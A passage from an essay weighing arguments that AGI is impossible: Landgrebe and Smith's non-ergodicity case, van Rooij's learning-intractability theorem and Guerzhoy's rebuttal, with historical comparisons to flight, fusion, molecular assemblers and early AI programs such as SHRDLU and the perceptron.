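They take an example of a *non*-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler tosses a fair coin again and again. Each time it lands heads, her money is multiplied by 1.5, and each time it lands tails, by 0.6. Averaged over many gamblers, one toss multiplies their money by

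(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

which is a gain of 5 per cent. But a single gambler who keeps playing will get about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. Her typical growth per toss is therefore

√0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5 per cent. Suppose everyone starts with £100 and tosses the coin 100 times. The expected sum at the end is about £13,150, but a gambler with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 pence left, and only about one in seven has made any money at all. A few colossal winners account for the high average.

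According to Landgrebe and Smith, this matters for AI because machine learning depends on averages. Training picks a network with a low average error on past examples. Statistical theory guarantees that the error will stay low on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and the world people live in are non-ergodic, so new cases will always come from a different distribution and the guarantee won't apply.

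However, a method can still work when the theorem that guaranteed its success no longer applies. A doctor who qualified in 1990 has no theorem to prove that today's patients resemble the ones she trained on, and some of their diseases didn't exist then, but she mostly copes. The gamble is also very easy to model. A few lines of arithmetic were enough to work out what happens to everyone who plays it, and a short program could simulate them all. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example is too simple to generalise to real complex systems. That is probably true, but then non-ergodicity alone can't make brains impossible to model mathematically.

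#### Three replies to the physical argument

If physics implies that a computer can simulate a brain, an argument that no computer could match one must have gone wrong somewhere. Landgrebe and Smith have three replies:

- The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture, and modern physics has only very incomplete models of nature, which mostly suit artificial or idealised settings.
- A simulation needs the equations that govern the brain and its exact starting state. A brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its environment, so nobody could obtain either.
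- Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single course of events in a non-ergodic system. It wouldn't be a model that could predict an open environment.

The first reply is fair, and it leaves the physical argument only probable. The second is a serious objection to any plan to build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, but it concerns what people can find out. Landgrebe and Smith say they don't claim that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody knew its equations and starting state, and they accept that brains may be simulable in principle. They are also materialists, so they don't think the mind has a non-physical part that a simulation would miss. So although they call AGI mathematically impossible, they have mostly argued that people can't build it on computers.

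The third reply seems to fail because a living woman is also a single course of events in a non-ergodic system, and she can't predict an open environment either. She forms some expectations, gets many of them wrong, and adjusts. If a simulation of her brain received signals from cameras and microphones and did the same, it would be as intelligent as she is.

### Whether a program needs a model

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, reviewed the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He says that it switches between two meanings of "cannot". The epistemic meaning is that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and the logical meaning is that there could never be one. The book's conclusion requires the logical claim, but its arguments are only for the epistemic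 one.

Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. He assumed that such a program existed and derived a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith cite this proof as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, but as Rapaport points out, they have no such derivation of their own. They concede that mathematicians will discover new types of models, but say that the discovery needed for artificial general intelligence is impossible. Their reasons are that it would have to go further than the invention of calculus and that leading physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg ruled it out. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus. Feynman and Heisenberg could also have been wrong about the future of mathematics.

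Like Chalmers, Rapaport denies that AGI needs a perfect model of the brain. Human ability varies, and a machine only needs to fall within the human range. Human drivers have never had the mathematically proven reliability that Landgrebe and Smith say self-driving cars need. Rapaport adds that people often build things they can't fully analyse, such as steam engines, which Landgrebe and Smith include among the systems that can't be modelled exactly.

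Rapaport's positive case is weaker. People get by with partial models of the world, which shows that partial models can be good enough, but not that anyone can write one that is good enough for a computer. Rapaport doubts that statistical learning will be enough on its own, and would combine it with older methods that represent common sense explicitly. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. The comparison counts against their claim of impossibility, but it supports optimists only if they have a method that could work.

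#### Programs that nobody wrote

A more basic problem is that "there is no program" does not follow from "there is no model". Engineers train a neural network by choosing a general design, supplying examples and letting an optimisation procedure adjust the connections, without starting from equations for the brain. Shepherds similarly bred good sheepdogs by choosing which dogs had puppies, without knowing how a dog's nervous system works.

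Landgrebe and Smith were aware of this in 2019. They count a trained network as a mathematical model, even though no person wrote it, because training produces what they call a "gigantically large equation". The argument would be invalid if a model had to be something a scientist writes down, because computers can run programs for which nobody has such a model. If a model is instead whatever a program computes, "no model, hence no program" is true but trivial, and the claim that human intelligence cannot be modelled only restates the conclusion. The argument then depends on whether training can find a good enough model.

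They gave three reasons to think it couldn't do so for conversation. Dialogues don't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model. They vary so much that nobody could ever collect enough of them. And much of what speakers mean goes unsaid, so a machine can't recover it from the words alone. At the time, they could fairly say that no machine came close to convincing dialogue. Since then, companies have built language models that hold long conversations on almost any subject, largely by training them on the kind of text that was supposed to be insufficient.

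Landgrebe and Smith now class language models as partial models of a complex system, and give mostly correct syntax as an example of what such models can capture. They reject high test scores as evidence that the models capture more, because they consider the tests compromised. Language models may well have gaps that no amount of training will close. But nothing in the three reasons suggested that a partial model could get this far, so they are a poor guide to the limits of partial models.

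#### Whether the argument forbids brains

An argument that rules out AGI should not also rule out human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith say that a human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they equate intelligence with this ability. They also hold that brains are wholly physical, so by their account some physical systems can do what they say no computer will.

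Landgrebe and Smith explain the difference by saying that computers have to run mathematical models and brains don't. This explains why their argument doesn't apply to brains, since brains came to exist without anyone modelling them. It is a much weaker reason to think the argument applies to computers. Evolution also worked without a model, and its environments kept changing, so it had no fixed distribution to learn from. If a blind search could succeed under those conditions, a search run on computers should be able to as well, unless something specific prevents it. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that no program has the abilities evolution found, but that is hard to reconcile with their admission that a brain's behaviour might be computable if people knew enough about it.

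### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and her colleagues can avoid this trouble because they grant that human thinking may be a kind of computation. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They claim that *finding* the right program by machine learning takes far too long.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from data about people. Her working conditions are much better than any real engineer's. Each data point pairs a situation, *s*, with something a person might do in it, *b*. The data contain no errors or bias, and she can draw as many pairs as she has time for. She may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The only limit on her program is the maximum length of its description, *K*.

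The standard she has to meet is very low. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ the set of those that would be human-like in situation *s*. A program that picked behaviours at random would be right with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|, where the bars mean "the number of". Dr Ingenia needs a program *A* for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

In words, the program must choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. The number *n* measures how complex the situations are, and ε(*n*) is the required margin, which may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. With *n* at 1,000, for example, a margin of one in a million could be enough. Her method only has to produce such a program with some probability, which may also shrink no faster than a fixed power of 1/*n*.

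Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning and claim that it is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, which a laptop can do in an instant. A method that takes 2*ⁿ* steps needs about 10³⁰, which is far too many to be practical. Specifically, they claim that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast general method, though nobody has proved it.

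The proof is by contradiction, and borrows a result about a different puzzle:

1. In the puzzle, called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of 0s and 1s and *y* is a single 0 or 1. She also receives a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program always predicts *y* from *x*, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. She has to say which.
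2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, even though the two cases could hardly be more different.
3. Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. One could feed it the pairs from the puzzle, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour.
4. The method would return a program. One could test this program on fresh pairs, repeat the whole process many times, and keep the best program.
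5. If the best program clearly beat chance, the first case would be true. If it didn't, the second would be.
6. That would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI engineers build in the near future will be a "decoy", which may look human but will go wrong in exponentially many situations. They think the same holds for single abilities, such as language or reasoning, because these also have to deal with an unlimited variety of situations. Breaking the mind into parts doesn't help either. If engineers could quickly model and combine the parts, they would have a fast method for the whole, which the theorem rules out.

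#### Whose behaviour the proof is about

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identifies a gap at the third step. The proof uses one symbol for two things. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with pairs that come from human behaviour, but they prove the theorem for pairs that may come from anywhere. Dr Ingenia's method could therefore work very well on human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's puzzle, in which case there is no contradiction.

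The travelling salesman problem illustrates the same mistake. Finding the shortest route through a set of towns is NP-hard in general, but if all the towns lie along one straight road, the salesman only has to drive from one end to the other and back. It would be wrong to cite the general result as proof that he can't plan this trip. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no fast method can learn *every* pattern of behaviour, which is close to what computer scientists already knew, but they didn't prove that human behaviour is one of the hard patterns.

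Guerzhoy shows that the proof, as it stands, would also rule out tasks that computers can already learn. If human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the mathematics is unchanged, so learning to label the photographs should be intractable, yet engineers did it in 2012. A defender could say the engineers were lucky, so Guerzhoy gives a simpler example. The proof would also imply that no computer can feasibly learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

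Van Rooij and colleagues require only that a program be able to generate the pairs quickly. Guerzhoy notes that they seem to regard this restriction as significant, but he argues that it excludes far too little. It allows, for example, people who talk in strings that break every rule of grammar. Real human behaviour is highly structured. A chess player makes legal moves, and what she sees has the regularities of natural scenes.

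A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Networks designed for images learn quickly from photographs because their structure suits them, but they would do very badly at Hirahara's puzzle. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, reported on a talk by van Rooij and gave the theorem with the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions all the time, and much of their skill lies in choosing them.

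One could try to repair the argument by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt messages with a secret key, and no program could learn to predict the result without the key. But nobody would say that an AI lacked general intelligence because it couldn't read minds, so Guerzhoy thinks the unlearnable part would have to be interesting in its own right. A more promising argument is that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones that are infeasible to learn from inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy doubts that they can do this in their heads. If they use pen and paper, the written steps could go into the training data and make the algorithm much easier to learn.

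The theorem's low standard also weakens van Rooij and colleagues' case. Almost every random string of letters is nonsense, so a program that answered at random would practically never give a sensible reply, whereas present chatbots often do. Van Rooij and colleagues say that careful tests show chatbots are only superficially like people. They may be right, but a system can be very unlike a person and still do far better than chance. No chatbot can refute the theorem, because it concerns what happens as situations become more and more complex, but the success of chatbots so far is some evidence that human behaviour isn't one of the hard patterns.

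Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. They argue that anyone who calls it inevitable must have a fast method that provably finds it. That is fair, but someone who thinks AGI is merely likely doesn't need a proof.

#### Evolution and children

The theorem is consistent with the fact that people can think. Van Rooij and colleagues designed it to hold even if every computation in a human head is fast, because the difficulty lies in finding the program, not in running it.

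It doesn't explain how brains came to exist, since evolution had to find the program somehow. A defender of the theorem can fairly reply that evolution never faced Dr Ingenia's problem. It didn't learn from examples of human behaviour, because there were no humans to observe. It favoured animals that left more descendants, and whatever the resulting animals did became human behaviour, so evolution didn't have to match a target set in advance.

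The theorem covers attempts to match human behaviour from samples of it. If it doesn't apply to evolution because evolution had no behaviour to copy, then it also doesn't apply to AI systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions. For example, a program can learn chess by playing against itself, using only the rules and the results, without seeing any human games.

Children are a harder case for the theorem, because they do learn from samples of human behaviour. A girl who grows up in Lisbon will speak Portuguese within a few years, after hearing a tiny fraction of the sentences she will later understand. A defender of the theorem has to say that evolution had already prepared her brain for the task. That is surely part of the explanation, but it is also Guerzhoy's point about inductive bias, that with the right starting point a physical system can learn to behave like a human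 being from a modest amount of data. Neither the theorem nor Guerzhoy's objection shows whether engineers can find such a starting point for software.

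## How natural precedents have fared in engineering

Theory doesn't settle whether engineers can build AGI, so many people look to history. Birds flew long before people did, and the sceptics who doubted that people would follow were wrong. Flight is the most famous success for the claim that people can do what nature does, but people have also tried to copy the Sun's fusion and the molecular machinery of living cells. In each case it helps to ask what the natural example showed, what it left open, what engineers built, and how long they took.

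### Newcomb's doubts about flight

In October 1903 a team led by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, launched a piloted flying machine by catapult from a houseboat on the Potomac, and it fell into the river. Two weeks later the astronomer Simon Newcomb explained in the Independent, a New York weekly, why he expected no one else to do better. He reprinted most of the article in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906), and had made much the same argument earlier in *Is the Airship Coming?* (Newcomb, 1901).

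Newcomb argued that the bird "does not prove that man can fly", because a flying machine, unlike a bird, has to carry a pilot, who is heavier than any bird that flies. He did find the argument from nature plausible at first sight. If a small bird that knows nothing of natural law flies with ease, then people, who have learned those laws and strung telegraph wires round the Earth, should be able to fly too. He also conceded that a model bird would fly if it moved its wings as a bird does and weighed no more than one.

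Newcomb's main argument was about scale. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by 2³, or eight, but its wing area by only 2², or four. Suppose an inventor makes a machine that fits in a watch case and can carry a button. If he doubles its dimensions, each square inch of wing has to support twice as much weight, and after enough doublings the machine can't lift even itself. Newcomb thought that flying animals reach their size limit with the condor. He predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer, that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a man would require a new metal or a new force.

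The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out speed. For wings of the same shape held at the same angle,

lift ∝ wing area × speed²

so the doubled machine can still fly if it goes √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. Newcomb had the answer in front of him, because earlier in the same chapter he notes that a flat surface can bear any required weight if it moves fast enough. Extra speed does cost power, and the larger machine needs about 41 per cent more of it for each pound of weight. That is a demand on engine builders, and no law of nature forbids them to meet it.

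Newcomb also asked how an aeroplane could land, since he expected it to fall like a dead mass as soon as it stopped. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had already made about two thousand glides in the 1890s and usually landed on his feet, though a crash in 1896 killed him.

Newcomb concluded that any hope for the flying machine must rest more on "general faith in what mankind is going to do" than on reasoning or experience. Eight weeks after his article appeared, on 17 December 1903, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four powered flights in North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

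### What the Wrights changed

The Wrights used spruce, muslin, wire and a petrol engine of about 12 horsepower. Langley's engine had about 52, so he hadn't failed for lack of power. The Wrights made a stiff, light structure by bracing two wings together like a bridge, whereas Newcomb had wanted a metal that was itself stiff and light. They tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Above all, they worked out how to keep the machine balanced by twisting the wings and moving a rudder, and they practised on gliders before adding an engine.

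Wilbur Wright got some help from birds when he noticed that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. But Orville later compared learning to fly from a bird to learning magic from a magician, because you see the trick only once you know what to look for. A bird flaps its wings both to stay up and to move forward, while aeroplanes have fixed wings for lift and a separate source of thrust. The English engineer George Cayley separated the two jobs in a 1799 design, 104 years before the Wrights flew. People who copied the flapping did much worse, and nobody kept a human-powered flapping machine in level flight until 2010, when one stayed up for about 20 seconds.

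Birds had shown that something heavier than air can hold itself up by moving wings through the air, but not whether an engine could do the work of muscle or whether a machine could lift a person. Newcomb was right that birds didn't settle those two questions, but he was wrong to think he had settled them himself, with a demonstration he considered as complete as any about a physical fact.

He denied only that anyone could fly with the materials, machinery and forces already known. In the magazine version, as Today in Science History quotes it, he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than any bird. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) asked what he would have said about a young man who had just flown from St. Louis to New York without any new force or material.

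Critics who think AGI needs a new discovery make the same kind of claim Newcomb did. His mistake doesn't refute them, since some problems do need a discovery. But he knew a great deal of physics and still mistook a lack of good designs for a natural limit.

### The Sun and fusion reactors

In nuclear fusion, light atomic nuclei join and release energy. In 1920, Arthur Eddington suggested that stars shine by turning hydrogen into helium, and he wondered whether people might one day control the process. If he was right, the Sun was a working example of fusion.

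The Sun holds its fuel together by gravity, which no reactor can copy, because that takes something close to the mass of a star. It also burns very slowly. Its core gives off only about 280 watts per cubic metre, less than a human body does. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, will hold about 840 cubic metres of hot fuel. At the Sun's rate, that much fuel would produce

840 × 280 ≈ 235,000 watts

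which is enough to run about a hundred kettles. ITER's designers are aiming for 500 million watts.

Engineers therefore use a different fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse far more readily than the ordinary kind. They heat it to around 150 million degrees, ten times as hot as the Sun's core. They either hold it in place with magnets or crush a tiny pellet of it with lasers so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart. The Sun uses neither method, so it isn't evidence that either one works.

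People first released fusion energy on a large scale in 1952, in a hydrogen bomb that used an atomic bomb to set off the fuel. This proved that an artificial device could produce fusion. Controlled fusion has been much harder. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that it would be achieved within two decades.

The most advanced laser fusion experiments are at the National Ignition Facility in California. In April 2025, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs it, researchers fired 2.08 megajoules of laser light at a target and got 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy back. That is about four times the energy of the laser light, but less than 3 per cent of the roughly 300 megajoules of electricity needed to fire the lasers. Newspapers often describe such results as producing more energy than went in,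 which is true only if you count just the laser light. A power station would also have to fire several times a second, while the facility fires roughly once a day.

As of 2025, after more than seventy years of work, no fusion reactor had produced more electricity than it consumed. ITER should give out ten times as much heat as its operators put into the fuel, but it will not generate electricity, and under the current plan it won't run on the full fuel mixture before 2039. In the terms used for AGI, physicists have known that fusion power is possible in principle since they understood the Sun, but people are still finding out whether they can build it at a price anyone would pay.

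### Cells and molecular assemblers

The engineer Eric Drexler made an argument from nature that is even closer to the one about brains. In 1986 he proposed molecular assemblers, machines that would build things by putting reactive molecules exactly where they are wanted, and he cited the living cell as evidence. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of his 1986 book, Drexler explains that a cell copies instructions from its DNA onto a strand of RNA, and a ribosome reads the strand and builds a protein to match, much as an automatic lathe follows a punched tape. Biologists have taken ribosomes apart into more than fifty molecules and mixed these in a test tube, where they formed working ribosomes again. So ribosomes don't need anything from the cell that chemistry can't supply.

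This shows that machines made of protein and RNA can build complicated molecules to order. Proteins stop working when they dry out, freeze or cook, but Drexler went on to argue that engineers will use protein machines to build better machines from tougher materials, such as diamond. He compared this to people using hands of flesh to make machines of steel.

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley disputed the second step in an exchange of letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He had earlier objected that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler answered that assemblers don't need such fingers, any more than enzymes and ribosomes do. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he wrote that enzymes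 and ribosomes work only in water, so they can't build anything that is unstable in water, and that biology has never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Enzyme-like chemistry without water, he argued, would belong to a vast area that had eluded chemists for centuries.

Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a dry space, and most unwanted reactions would never start because the molecules would meet only where the machine put them. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually give the wrong reaction, and that this method could reliably make very few products.

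Neither man proved his case. Smalley took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea couldn't work, but something can be possible even if nobody has a plan for it yet. Drexler said that his calculations had withstood a decade of scrutiny, which is weaker evidence than a working assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, defends Drexler by pointing out that the ribosome already builds one class of precise molecules by positioning their parts, and that it is unclear why there should be no other classes. This is a good answer to anyone who calls programmed assembly impossible in general, but it is little evidence that the stiff, diamond-like structures Drexler wanted are within reach.

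The physicist Richard Jones accepted more of Drexler's argument but still rejected its conclusion. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), he called the example of cells Drexler's most compelling argument. But very small objects face unfamiliar conditions, in which water molecules constantly knock them about and surfaces stick to one another. Over billions of years, cells have evolved to exploit these conditions, using soft parts that assemble themselves as they jostle together and work by changing shape. Small diamond gears would have to work despite the same jostling and stickiness. Jones concluded that the example of cells favours soft, wet machines, and that Drexler's route was the least likely to succeed, though he didn't think it broke any physical law. A magazine that carried a later article by Jones was less careful, with a contents page that said tiny medical robots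 "violate the laws of physics", according to Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*

#### What people have built since

The first step of Drexler's argument has held up well. Chemists can fold a long strand of DNA into almost any shape by adding short strands that pin distant parts of it together. In *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* (2022), Courbet, Hansen and colleagues designed proteins from scratch that assembled into an axle with a rotor around it, both in the test tube and in living cells. These are machine parts and far simpler than a ribosome, but in 1986 Drexler wrote that biochemists couldn't yet design a large protein that would fold as they wished.

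The second step has produced almost nothing. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (Bradford, Hutchings and colleagues, 2026) reports little success in building working machines of the hard kind in the decades since Drexler proposed them.

This failure is only weak evidence against dry assemblers, because few people tried to develop them. In 2005 Jones listed six things that supporters should do, such as simulating their gears with realistic heat and friction. In an interview quoted in Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, he said that there had been some progress on three of them, but that it seemed to stop around 2008. The institute, which Drexler co-founded, added that it saw no sign of the necessary investment.

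### The same dispute about brains

Drexler and Smalley agreed that ribosomes build molecules, just as nearly everyone in the debate over AGI agrees that people think. They disagreed about whether an ability found in one material could be reproduced in another. Drexler thought a ribosome's essential feature was that it follows instructions to put molecules in place, while Smalley thought its work depended heavily on water. Similarly, people who expect AGI on computers think the essential feature of a brain is how it processes information, while Kelly thinks only something like brain tissue could do it at a useful speed.

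Smalley's objection applies less strongly to brains. An assembler has to produce physical objects, so the chemistry of its surroundings limits what it can make. Thinking only has to produce information, which is also why Searle's simulated storm was a poor comparison.

Jones's objection applies better to AGI. Evolution fitted the brain's design to cells, which are slow and unreliable but use very little energy, whereas chips are fast and precise but use a lot of power. A faithful copy of a brain might therefore be poorly suited to a chip, as diamond gears would be to water. That would be a reason to expect a successful AGI to be organised differently from a brain, as aeroplanes are from birds. But the greater the difference, the weaker the brain is as evidence that the AGI will work.

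### What makes a precedent strong

A natural precedent is strongest when the artificial version uses the same mechanism and materials at the same scale. The cases vary considerably in how closely they meet these conditions.

| Natural example and artificial version | Mechanism | Materials | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and aeroplane | Same source of lift, different thrust | Different | Much larger | Flew in 1903 |
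| Sun and fusion reactor | Also fusion, but without gravity | Different fuel | Much smaller | No net electricity as of 2025 |
| Cell and designed protein machine | Similar | Same | Same | Simple parts work |
| Cell and dry assembler | Different | Different | Similar | None built |
| Brain and AGI on computers | Depends on the design | Different | Unknown | Disputed |

The aeroplane differs from the bird about as much as the fusion reactor differs from the sun, so nobody could have predicted how each would turn out by counting differences. When a machine works differently from its natural example, the example is weaker evidence that the machine will work, and the designer needs some other reason to expect success, but the difference doesn't show that the machine will fail. The Wrights had their gliders and wind tunnel, and fusion researchers have the hydrogen bomb, decades of calculations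 and a series of reactors that have come closer to the goal.

Some differences also matter much more than others. Replacing feathers with muslin did no harm, because a wing of either material pushes air downwards, but a fusion reactor has to work without the gravity that holds the Sun's fuel together. This is easy to see in hindsight, but Newcomb thought muscle was one of the differences that mattered, and he had no simple way to check. People who argue about brains and computers are in his position, because nobody knows which features of a brain are essential to intelligence.

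### Why three cases give no success rate

This section uses flight, fusion and assemblers because they are famous and instructive. They are not a random sample of everything people have tried to copy from nature, so counting them as a success, a partial success and a failure would not show that such attempts succeed about half the time.

A list of attempts to copy nature would include many forgotten failures. Newcomb mentions one from the 1890s, when Congress paid for an expedition to Texas to make clouds produce rain by setting off explosives in the sky. He thought this no more sensible than trying to raise the tide in New York Harbor with dynamite.

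This kind of forgetting can distort a success rate enormously. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers have tried to copy 200 natural abilities and managed 10, a success rate of 5 per cent. If people remember all 10 successes but only two of the failures, the rate will seem to be 10 out of 12, or 83 per cent. (Davidson's list of ambitious technologies had the same problem, which is why he adjusted for it.)

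Even with a complete list, it would be hard to decide what counts as a success or a failure. Fusion power isn't a failure yet, since it may work in 2050, and the same is true of any project that people haven't abandoned. The count also depends on how the goal is described. People who tried to fly like birds by flapping failed for centuries, but the 1903 airplane counts as a success if the goal was to stay up on wings. Similarly, someone who treats AGI as a copy of the brain can make the record look better or worse by choosing how much the copy must have in common with the brain.

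## What toy examples show

People who reject the leprechaun comparison also point out that engineers have been building machines with some intelligence since the 1950s. Most of the early ones were toys, and the most admired of these was SHRDLU.

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU around 1970, as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The program took typed English orders about a simulated table with coloured blocks, some pyramids and a box, and carried them out with a simulated arm. If someone told SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box, the program could work out which block the second "it" meant. It could also answer the convoluted question "does the shortest thing the tallest pyramid's support supports support anything green?"

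SHRDLU interpreted sentences by combining grammar with facts about the table. An order to put the blue pyramid on the block in the box is ambiguous, because "on the block" may describe which pyramid to pick up or where to put it. The program checked whether a blue pyramid was already on a block and chose the reading that fitted. To carry out an order, it worked backwards from the goal. A pyramid can go on a cube only if the top is clear, so SHRDLU first moved anything that was there. It also recorded its reasons, so it could answer correctly when someone asked why it had moved a block.

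Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, expected to learn a lot from a collection of "micro-worlds" like this one. They admitted that each was a "fairyland", so simplified that almost everything true in it would be false of the real world.

SHRDLU was never extended beyond its tabletop of blocks. It had a list of every object there, nothing moved unless the arm moved it, and Winograd could define each word by hand. Few other subjects are like that. A user could tell SHRDLU which blocks she owned, for example, and it would answer questions about them correctly. But the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon pointed out that it did so by checking whether a block was tagged as owned. Nothing in the program connected owning a block with being able to sell it, lend it or complain when somebody steals it. To add those connections, a programmer would have to explain money,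 promises and theft, and each of these would need further explanations. Winograd later said he had worked through the published conversation line by line, and that the program might well have failed on a question unlike the ones in it.

### How choices multiply

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He found the results disappointing and gave "combinatorial explosion" as a general reason. A program that plans by trying sequences of actions has to consider more of them as its world grows. With *b* choices at each step and *n* steps, there are *bⁿ* possible plans. The table shows how long a computer would take to check them all at a million per second.

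| Choices at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 seconds | 2.8 hours | 3.2 million years |
| 100 | 2.8 hours | 3.2 million years | 3 × 10²⁶ years |

Someone who tested only the top left case would think the program worked very well. Faster computers don't help much, because with ten choices at each step, a machine a thousand times as fast can plan only three steps further in the same time.

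Researchers already knew about the problem. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess. To deal with this, researchers gave programs rules of thumb for ignoring most of the options. Lighthill objected that these rules came from people's knowledge of each particular problem, so they wouldn't carry over to others. Britain cut most of its funding for AI after his report.

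He was right about the programs of his time. But the explosion of possibilities defeats only methods that must examine most of them or need a person to say which to ignore. A typical turn in the board game Go has about 250 legal moves. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned for itself which moves were worth considering, and in 2016 it beat one of the world's best players.

### The monkey and the moon

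The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation in the 1950s, attributed much early optimism to what he called the first-step fallacy, which is treating an early success as progress towards a distant goal without showing that the same approach can reach it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term and described it as the belief that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

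In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives examples of people describing an AI system as a step toward something larger. People hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM described Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as a first step into a new era of computing. Others called GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a step toward general intelligence. Mitchell thinks people who describe systems this way assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single continuum, so that any progress in narrow intelligence brings general intelligence closer.

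The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave up on micro-worlds and still ran into the same trouble. In the 1980s he built insect-like robots that walked around real rooms without any internal model of them. In 1993 he skipped the intermediate steps of reptiles and mammals and began building Cog, a robot with a human-shaped upper body that was supposed to develop some of a child's abilities. Cog learned to follow moving objects with its eyes and to reach for things, but it never came close to a child, and MIT retired it after about ten years. The insect robots were still a first step towards robot vacuum cleaners, and a company Brooks co-founded went on to sell millions of those.

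The monkey comparison is convincing because everyone knows what stops the monkey. The tallest trees are a little over 100 metres high and the moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. Nobody knows how tall the trees are in AI. Someone who accuses an AI researcher of the first-step fallacy therefore has to say what will stop her, since some first steps do lead to the goal. (The Wright brothers became interested in flight after their father gave them a toy helicopter powered by a rubber band, though the larger copies they built as boys flew badly.)

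The perceptron was a first step that led further than its critics expected. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated this simple neural network by teaching it to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it to grow into a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence, which is a clear case of the fallacy.

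In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that perceptrons of the simplest kind can't learn certain very easy tasks. One is to answer 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise to answer 0. Such a perceptron multiplies the inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and answers 1 if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. To get all four cases right, it would need

- 0 ≤ *t*, so that it answers 0 when both inputs are 0;
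- *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*, so that it answers 1 when only one input is 1;
- *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*, so that it answers 0 when both inputs are 1.

The middle line implies that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than *t*, which contradicts the last line. So no choice of weights works.

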